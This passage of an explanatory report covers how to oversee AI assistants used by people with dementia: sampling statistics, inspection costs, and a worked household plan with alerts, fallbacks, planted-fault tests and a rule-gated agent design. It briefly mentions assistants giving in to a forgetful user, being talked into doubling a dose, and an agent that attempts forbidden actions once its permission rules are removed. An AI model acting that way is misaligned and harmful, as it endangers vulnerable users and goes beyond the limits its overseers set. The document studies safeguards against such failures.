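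n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a fault that occurs in one session in 10,000, a reviewer needs to check about 30,000 sessions.

The required sample size does not depend on the number of users, so a sample of 30,000 sessions works as well for 100 million users as for one million. At five minutes a session, reviewing it takes 2,500 hours, which is less than a year's work for two reviewers. Alerts, however, increase in proportion to the number of users. Sampling is hardest for small vendors, because a company with 1,000 users would have to read every session for a month to reach the same sample size.

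A reviewer who checks 30,000 sessions for a fault and never finds it can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one session in 10,000. If a million users each have one session a day, that could still mean almost 100 harmful sessions a day.

In practice the sample should be larger, because a single wrong answer about water tablets could be a one-off, while three would suggest a shared fault. A 95% chance of seeing at least three takes about 6.3/p sessions, or 63,000 when p is 1 in 10,000. If reviewers recognise only one faulty answer in three, as the doctors in Biro's study did, they need three times as many sessions.

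### Faults that affect a small group

Now suppose the fault affects only 1% of users and appears in one in 10,000 of their sessions. Across all users, it appears in one session in a million. A random sample would need three million sessions, which would take 167 reviewers a year to read. If the reviewers could draw the sample from the affected group, 30,000 sessions would be enough again.

People with dementia may well be a small group among a general assistant's users, like the gullible 2% in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. An assistant that gives in when a user forgets she has taken her tablet could look excellent in a random sample, because most users remember taking theirs.

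If the vendor offers an impaired-user mode, reviewers can sample from the people who have it switched on. To reach others without labelling any particular user as impaired, they could select sessions by behaviour, such as asking the same question three times in one session. Suppose this rule selects 5% of all sessions, including 60% of those by the affected group. That group then accounts for 12% of the selected sessions, compared with 1% of all sessions. The sample needed falls from three million to 250,000, provided that the fault is as common in the group's selected sessions as in its other sessions.

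Choosing which conversations to review by topic also helps. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations. A reviewer looking for bad medical advice could skip the software conversations and read 18,000 sessions instead of 30,000.

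### Faults in a single home

Suppose Maureen's assistant has a saved note that her brother Arthur, who died in 2011, is coming to stay. The note causes a mistake in one in ten of her sessions, but only one in ten million sessions across all users. A central reviewer would need to read 30 million sessions, which is every user's sessions for a month, to have a 95% chance of seeing an example. Even then, the reviewer might not recognise the mistake, because the conversation may not show that Arthur is dead.

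Colin knows that he is. Since p is one in ten for Maureen's own sessions, he needs to check only about 30 of them, or a month's worth. At five minutes each, this would take two and a half hours, or much less with a good summary of the log.

A central reviewer can still estimate how common such faults are. If one home in 1,000 has a dangerously out-of-date note, checking the saved notes in 3,000 homes would probably find one, as long as somebody in each home could say which notes were true. The vendor might then make notes about visits expire after a week. This would prevent many personal faults, but the assistant could still save a new note about Arthur tomorrow.

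### Visiting every home

An inspector could visit Maureen, talk to her and check her assistant's settings. If this took four hours a year per user, including travel, covering a million users would require about 2,700 inspectors, each working 1,500 hours a year. The CQC's entire staff, including lawyers and call handlers, was equivalent to 3,480 full-time employees in November 2025, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2026).

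The Care Quality Commission spent about £60,000 per employee on pay, based on the pay bill and staff numbers in its *Annual report and accounts 2024/25* (2026). At that rate, 2,700 inspectors would cost roughly £160 million a year, or £160 per user. By comparison, all adult social care services in England paid about £92 million in fees in 2023/24, based on the Commission's *Levels of activity, staffing and funding*. Care homes are cheaper to inspect per person because one visit can cover 40 residents, whereas most assistants are in separate homes.

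Four hours may also be optimistic. The Care Quality Commission's *Performance, Finance and People Report (Quarter 4)* (2026) reports 6,382 completed assessments in 2025/26, fewer than two per member of staff. Those assessments were much more thorough than a check on one assistant, and many staff do other work. But inspectors of assistants would also have to write reports and follow up on their findings.

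American nursing homes show that even a large inspection budget may not be enough. Inspecting 13,912 homes in the 2026 financial year costs about $576 million, or $41,000 per home, according to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS still expected states to complete only 67% of the standard inspections on schedule. Visits prompted by complaints outnumbered standard inspections six to one in 2024, and CMS has cut back standard inspections to pay for them, which is bad for people who cannot complain.

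Guardianship offers another way to divide the work. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes close supervision of 64,456 deputyships in England and Wales. The office commissioned 10,647 visits that year, including some to attorneys or the people they represent. It also had 10.6 million powers of attorney on its register, far too many to supervise closely, so it mostly waits for somebody to raise a concern about one.

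It received 13,183 concerns about attorneys and deputies and accepted 28% of them for investigation. Investigations took 198 working days on average, against a target of 70. About 13% led to court action, and 82% needed no further action. The 82% includes problems resolved during the investigation, so it is not a false-alarm rate. A similar system for assistants could be affordable if a few high-risk users received regular visits and everyone else relied on investigations of reported concerns. But it would be slow and would miss users whose families had noticed nothing.

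Random visits would be a better use of a few inspectors. At four hours a visit, one inspector could see 375 homes a year. If one home in 100 had a serious personal fault, the inspector would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. The other 999,625 users would get no direct protection, but the regulator would learn how often families miss such faults.

### Comparing the reviewers

The costs here are illustrative and assume a million users. If a reviewer costs £60,000 a year and works 1,500 hours, each hour costs £40. Family members are unpaid, but ten minutes of review a week for each user adds up to nearly nine hours a year. Across all users, that equals the work of 5,800 full-time staff, more than twice the number of inspectors needed to visit every home.

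| Reviewer | What they see | Cost per user per year | Speed | Independence | Faults they are best placed to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | One user's daily life, alerts and log summaries | Nearly 9 unpaid hours | Same day to a week | Independent of the vendor, but may want the user's money | Personal |
| Clinician | The user's health and medicines, and some of the assistant's answers | £40 for one hour | Next working day for an alert, otherwise the next appointment | Usually independent, unless the vendor pays them | Personal faults in health advice; shared ones if they sample many users' answers |
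| Vendor | Every session it hosts, and its own incident records | About £1 with two-stage screening, £12 with one stage | Minutes to hours | None | Shared |
| Regulator | The vendor's records, test results and some homes | 6p for 375 random visits, £160 to visit everyone | Months to years | Strong, if the vendor cannot influence its funding or staff | Shared, and how common personal faults are |
| Independent auditor | Test conversations and a random sample of real ones | 10p to read 30,000 sessions | Weeks to months | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Shared, including those in a small group if the sample comes from it |

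## Setting up and testing oversight for one user

No single reviewer catches everything, so a household needs several, and somebody has to decide who answers which alert. In an invented example, Jean is 79, a retired dressmaker in Sheffield who has moderate dementia and lives alone. Her daughter Ruth lives in Singapore and holds a lasting power of attorney for her health and welfare. Her nephew Neil lives ten minutes away, pays her bills and holds a lasting power of attorney for her finances. Her next-door neighbour, Farida, has a key. A carer comes every morning, and a telecare centre answers alarms around the clock. The assistant gives Jean reminders, orders her shopping and keeps her company.

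### Giving each task an owner

Ruth and Neil go through the tasks with Jean on a good morning. For each task, they ask whether she would notice a mistake and how much it could hurt her. They agree on these rules.

| Task | What the assistant may do | Reviewer | Alert | Response time | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reminders | Whatever Jean asks | Ruth, monthly | Jean ignores every reminder for half a day | 1 hour | Farida knocks |
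| Tablet reminders | Read out the pharmacist's list, never change it | Neil for missed doses, pharmacist for the list | Evening dose still in the dispenser at 20:00; any reminder that differs from the list | 1 hour for a dose, next working day for the list | Telecare centre rings Jean and follows the pharmacist's note on late doses; Ruth rings the pharmacy about the list |
| Shopping | Order from two shops, up to £50 a week | Neil; Ruth can view the bank account | Repeat order, charge from a new shop, or anything over £50 | 24 hours | Any pending order waits, and Ruth gets the alert |
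| Conversation | Talk about anything, but not advise a change of medicine or play a romantic partner | Ruth, from a monthly summary | Jean sounds frightened or talks of harming herself | 15 minutes | Telecare centre rings Jean |
| Messages from strangers | Hold them until a person has read them | Ruth or Neil, whoever is on duty | Request for money, her address or a meeting | 4 hours | The message stays on hold |
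| Emergencies | Call for help without asking anybody | Telecare centre | Fall, chest pain or a cry for help | 2 minutes | Assistant rings 999 |

The rule about strangers exists because Ruth asked Jean how she would tell a friend from a fraudster, and Jean could not explain. If she had been able to, strangers' messages would go straight to her.

Ruth is in Singapore, seven or eight hours ahead of Sheffield, so she can be on duty from eleven at night until three in the afternoon Sheffield time, when Neil is mostly asleep or at work. Neil covers the rest. Ruth cannot visit, so anything that needs a visit goes to Neil, Farida or the telecare centre.

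The response times are guesses based on how quickly each harm would happen, and families will disagree about some of them. Lai and colleagues built software that graded simulated answers to follow-up questions as high, medium or low concern. They point out that carers may disagree about whether a missed meal is urgent. Their software also handled answers such as "I don't remember" poorly, and Jean gives that answer several times a day. Her assistant should treat it as no answer and ask about something she can see.

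### When nobody answers the door

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hillingdon (25 005 556)* (2026) shows why the last column matters. It concerns a woman with cognitive decline who lived alone while her son lived in Ireland. In February 2025 her carer got no answer at the door two days running. Each time, the carer told the office, which said to move on. Under the care company's own procedure, a manager should have tried to contact her family and her social worker, then called the police if nobody could confirm she was safe.

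Her son could not reach her for a few days, so he asked a neighbour with a key to check on her. By his account, the neighbour found her on the bed, disoriented and blue from lack of oxygen. The house was so cold that the olive oil had gone solid. The Ombudsman found that the council had not told the company what to do if no one answered the door, although it could have anticipated this.

Jean's instructions fit on an index card. If she should be at home and has not answered the assistant, the phone or the door for 30 minutes, Farida goes in with the key. If Farida is out, the telecare centre sends someone. If nobody has got in after an hour, the centre rings the police.

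Ruth and Neil are both told when this starts, even if help is already on its way. In *Southampton City Council (24 001 037)* (2024), the Ombudsman found that an alarm service had called an ambulance for a woman but had not told her daughter. The card also works only if staff follow it. A care company in *Royal Borough of Kensington & Chelsea (25 003 062)* (2026) also had a no-reply policy but did not follow it when a woman recovering from a stroke fell at home.

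### Stopping the assistant

Jean can switch the assistant off whenever she likes. Ruth, Neil and the morning carer can each pause a single task, and the vendor can pause all of them. Restarting a task after a fault takes two people, its reviewer and one other, in case the reviewer wants to restart it only because they are tired of the alerts.

Each task needs a replacement that works without the assistant:

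- The pill dispenser has its own beeper, and the carer checks it every morning.
- Neil has a standing supermarket order that he can switch on from his phone.
- A pendant alarm connects Jean to the telecare centre on a separate line.
- Neil or Farida looks in at six o'clock, and Jean goes to a lunch club on Tuesdays.

When the assistant is off, company is the hardest thing to replace, because a visitor who comes at six can't keep Jean company through the afternoon. Once every three months, the family should tell everyone, switch the assistant off for a day, and see how Jean manages. If she misses a meal, the backup arrangements need improving. If she is distraught by lunchtime, she may have come to depend on the assistant too much.

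### Separating proposals from permission

These rules protect Jean only if the software has to obey them. Medda and Gong describe a design for this called Governed Closed-loop Agent Coordination. A language model interprets what has happened and proposes a next step, and separate software with fixed rules permits or refuses it. The task stays open, with a named owner and a deadline, until someone confirms the outcome or another person accepts responsibility for it.

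The rules sort actions into five classes. Under the first three, the software may record events, make suggestions, and take small, reversible steps that the care plan already allows, such as giving a reminder. The fourth class, sharing a summary or starting a professional review, needs a named person's approval. The fifth includes diagnosing an illness, changing a medicine and restraining somebody. The software has no command for any of these, so Jean's dose would not change even if a fraudster talked the model into doubling it.

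An action can go ahead only if

C × R × P × Q = 1

Each letter is 1 if a check succeeds and 0 if it fails. C covers consent and purpose, R the roles of the people involved, P the class of action and any approval it needs, and Q the quality of the data. A risk score must also fall within the range set for that action. The model then ranks whatever actions remain by

B − λ₁H − λ₂W − λ₃U

where B is the expected benefit, H the possible harm, W the work it makes for people and U the uncertainty. The care service sets the weights (the λs). Saving Neil a phone call can therefore decide between two permitted actions, but it cannot make up for missing consent.

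Medda and Gong illustrate the design with a medication device that has no record of a scheduled dose. In Jean's house it would work like this:

1. The software notes that the dispenser has no record of the evening dose. Jean may have missed it, but she may also have taken it elsewhere, or the device may be broken. The software looks up her care plan, any known absence, recent faults and earlier replies.
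2. The model proposes a response to fit. If the dispenser has been faulty all week, it proposes a repair. If nothing explains the gap, it proposes a reminder or a question to Jean.
3. The fixed rules check the proposal. A reminder can go out at once. If Jean has withdrawn her consent for Neil to hear about her tablets, the rules block a message to him and use the service's approved route instead.
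4. If someone agrees to follow up, the software records their name and a deadline. If they don't reply, it tries the next person and keeps the task open.
5. Suppose Neil reports that Jean took the tablet at his house. That can settle the question of who needs to do what, but it does not prove that she swallowed it. If she did miss the dose, a clinician decides what to do.

Medda and Gong tested three systems on 18 scripted sequences of events, each with a required ending. Their full design passed all 18. A simple trigger system, in which each event sets off a preset action, passed two, and a stand-in for a language model with no lasting memory and no fixed rules passed one. Six of the sequences should have ended with a task still open. The full design kept the task open in all six, and the two simpler systems did so in none.

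They also removed one component at a time. Without the permission rules, the design passed 13 traces and attempted five forbidden actions. Without its record of unfinished tasks, it passed only 12. These totals depend on which traces the researchers wrote, but the second result resembles what happened in Hillingdon, where nobody was responsible for following up on an unanswered door once the carer had reported it.

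The perfect score shows only that the software conforms to its design. The test used no patient data, so it cannot show whether patients benefit. The comparison with the two simpler designs is also weak evidence, because they lacked the features that most of the traces tested. The researchers wrote the proposed action into each trace instead of having a language model propose it, so the test did not measure how well a model would interpret Jean's evening.

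People with dementia have tried a system with some of the same safeguards. Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Care*, built an assistant that can read a person's list of medicines and allergies but cannot change it, since only the caregiver's side of the system can do that. The software checks each request before planning an action, while filling in the details, and just before changing any record. If a request is unclear, it asks a question instead of guessing.

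Four women with mild to moderate dementia, aged 84 on average, used the assistant to add a to-do item and a calendar entry and to look up their allergies. They completed the tasks and rated it 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness. The pilot did not test whether the assistant would stop a dangerous request. Users might trust it just as much if a relative had entered the wrong allergy, so a pharmacist should check Jean's list before the software relies on it.

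### Planting faults

Ruth will not know whether the arrangement works until something goes wrong, so she should cause a few problems on purpose. Airports have tested security officers this way for years, using X-ray machines that insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of real luggage and record whether the officer spots them. The tests also give officers practice, which matters because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

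*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. Officers who spotted more of the fakes were more likely to catch testers carrying real prohibited items in their bags. But officers caught the fakes more often than the real items, probably because some fakes looked artificial. A planted charge from "Test Shop Ltd" would also be too easy to spot, because the name looks fake.

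Three faults would cover Jean's main risks:

- A false charge. A friend of Ruth's who runs an online shop charges £38 to Jean's card and refunds it after the test.
- A wrong dose reminder. The vendor puts a reminder for two blood-pressure tablets instead of one into a test copy of the assistant, connected to the real reviewers. Jean never hears it.
- A stranger asking to meet. A tester writes to Jean's real account and suggests the station café. Farida sits with Jean in case the message gets through.

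Jean should agree to the tests beforehand if she can. Her reviewers should know that tests happen but not when, and nobody should plant a fault in the task they review. Each test needs a fixed end, when the tester tells everyone it was a test, so that Neil doesn't report an invented man to the police. Testers should check emergency calls through an announced drill with the telecare centre, because a fake emergency could tie up an ambulance.

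The results might look like this.

| Planted fault | Who should notice | Who noticed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| £38 charge, Monday 10:00 | Neil, within 24 hours | Ruth, reading the bank statement on Sunday | 6 days 4 hours |
| Double dose, Wednesday 09:00 | Fixed rules at once, pharmacist by the end of Thursday | The rules blocked it, but no person noticed | Test ended after 32 hours |
| Stranger, Friday 18:00 | Neil, within 4 hours | Neil | 25 minutes |

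Neil had muted the shopping alerts after two weeks of messages about repeat orders of milk. The family can exempt milk from the alerts and ask him to turn them back on. The pharmacy's alert went to someone who had left in the spring, and the fallback also failed because Ruth never heard that the alert had gone unanswered. Blocking the double dose protected Jean that day, but the underlying fault would have kept producing double doses. Both tests need repeating after the repairs.

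Three tests can expose a broken link, but they cannot measure how reliable the arrangement is. A system that works only half the time would still pass three tests in a row one time in eight. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 fake threats per officer to compare officers roughly, and several hundred to judge one officer with confidence. Neil would quit long before he had completed that many tests. A vendor could instead run the same three tests in 1,000 willing homes and publish how many people noticed and how quickly.

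### What goes wrong later

Anoush Summers, who was 77 and lived alone in Hackney, had a wrist alarm and two care visits a day. On 6 January 2024 somebody reported the alarm broken, but nobody repaired or replaced it. She fell on 11 January, and nobody found her until nine the next morning. She died of hypothermia two days later. According to BBC News' *Council warned over broken alarm after woman dies*, the last carer to see her had not read the notes and did not know about the fault. The coroner found that the lack of a working alarm had probably contributed to her death, and that the council and the care company had no clear system for who should report faults. In *Anoush Summers*, Buckett (2024) addressed a warning to both the council and the company.

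When it is unclear which of two people is responsible for an alert, it can easily go unanswered. One named person, such as the morning carer, should be responsible for Jean's pendant and press it every Monday to test it. If it fails, the carer stays responsible until a replacement is working, and Jean gets extra visits until then.

Reviewers also die, move away or lose interest. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) describes a guardian whose report on the person's well-being was 17 months overdue. The court had ordered the guardian to appear and then issued an arrest warrant, but the guardian was still serving. Court staff told the auditors that they often had nobody to replace a bad guardian. If Jean's family has named substitutes, the assistant can send each reviewer a test alert every month and switch to that reviewer's substitute after two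 go unanswered.

A test alert would not reveal that Jean and Neil have stopped speaking, so somebody has to ask Jean. If they have fallen out, Ruth can move his alerts to the substitute the same day, but a quarrel does not end his power of attorney. Jean can revoke it if she still has the capacity, Neil can give it up, or the Court of Protection can remove him. If Jean named a replacement attorney when she signed the power of attorney, that person can then take over.

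An update can undo an arrangement that was working. Medda and Gong's design suspends automatic actions after a change to the model, the rules, the memory format or the tools, until the system passes its tests again. The tests for Jean's assistant might be a dozen fixed questions, including one in which she insists that she hasn't taken her tablet. Neil's standing order would cover the shopping in the meantime. But if the vendor updates the model every fortnight, Jean will keep losing her assistant. Reminders to take her tablets should therefore run on ordinary software that model updates don't affect.

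Restrictions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. Minnesota's courts do not systematically review whether people still need a guardian, and people who no longer had one told auditors how hard it had been to end the guardianship. A brief from the US Administration for Community Living cites a study of four states that found only 275 cases of ending guardianship in three years. That number is very small, though nobody can say how many cases there should have been without knowing how many people could have managed alone.

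Jean's restrictions should expire unless somebody renews them and writes down why. If Neil cuts her weekly budget from £50 to £20 in November, while an infection is confusing her, it should go back to £50 automatically on 1 February. Her tablet rules should be reviewed on a set date rather than expire, because letting them lapse while Neil is on holiday could put her in hospital.

### If Jean had no relatives

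Suppose Jean has neither Ruth nor Neil, and Farida has moved away. In one of Medda and Gong's traces, the user has no family carer, so the software has to pass the task to a professional service. In practice, a service must already have agreed to take it.

England and Wales have paid advocates for people in this position. The official guidance *Making decisions* says the NHS and local authorities must make Independent Mental Capacity Advocates available. VoiceAbility's *Independent Mental Capacity Advocacy (IMCA)* says these advocates support someone who lacks capacity for a particular decision and has no suitable family or friends to consult. The decisions include serious medical treatment and a stay of more than eight weeks in a care home. Cardiff University describes the advocate's main role as finding out the person's wishes and feelings.

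So Jean would probably get an advocate if the council proposed moving her into a home, but nobody has to appoint one to check her assistant. The Local Government Association's *Briefing* says that when a person cannot instruct the advocate, the decision-maker gives the instructions, and this may be the official the advocate needs to challenge. The advocate must still act in the person's best interests.

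Volunteers can offer more time. Public News Service (2019) listed programmes in Ohio where volunteers served as legal guardians. In one, 40 volunteers looked after 90 people, and in another, six looked after ten. A volunteer with two people to visit can get to know both, but at the first programme's ratio, a million users would need about 440,000 volunteers. A volunteer visitor without a guardian's powers could notice that Jean had stopped eating properly, but could not freeze her bank card.

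A public guardian can make decisions for her. These are American officials who act for people with nobody else. Virginia's programme, for example, serves adults who are poor, incapacitated and without a suitable relative or friend, according to PGCAB (2025), its advisory board. (England's Public Guardian supervises deputies but does not act as one, so a council or a solicitor would usually take that role for Jean.)

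Public guardians are hard to get. Nebraska limits its public guardians to an average of 20 people each. Flatwater Free Press' *No capacity* reports that in the year to October 2025, the state's public guardian office accepted two of 124 nominations outright and later took 32 of the 121 cases on its waiting list. A private guardian charged with stealing from a client still had six people in her care nearly five months after her arrest. Lawyers had asked the public office to take over three of them, but it had no room.

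A court order obliged Alaska's public guardians to keep accepting cases, and by December 2023 they had two to three times the typical maximum, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska's public guardians are overloaded with cases* (2023). Even at Nebraska's limit, a guardian who works 1,500 hours a year has less than an hour and a half a week for all of each person's money, housing and medical decisions. Guardians with that workload will not read an assistant's log every day.

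Jean would therefore need all three kinds of help, each with a small job. The telecare centre would take every urgent alert, and the pharmacist would keep the tablet list. A council deputy would handle the shopping alerts in office hours, and unusual orders would stay on hold until then. A volunteer would visit weekly, press the pendant and ask Jean how she was getting on with the assistant. An advocate would help set the rules and review them once a year. The council would have to pay for this work voluntarily.

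Medda and Gong warn against letting software make more of the important decisions just because no family is available. Tightening every rule would be equally wrong. Holding back strangers' messages does Jean little harm while she has Ruth and Neil, but without them a stranger may be her only chance of making a friend. If a man from the lunch club writes to suggest coffee, the volunteer could go with her the first time.
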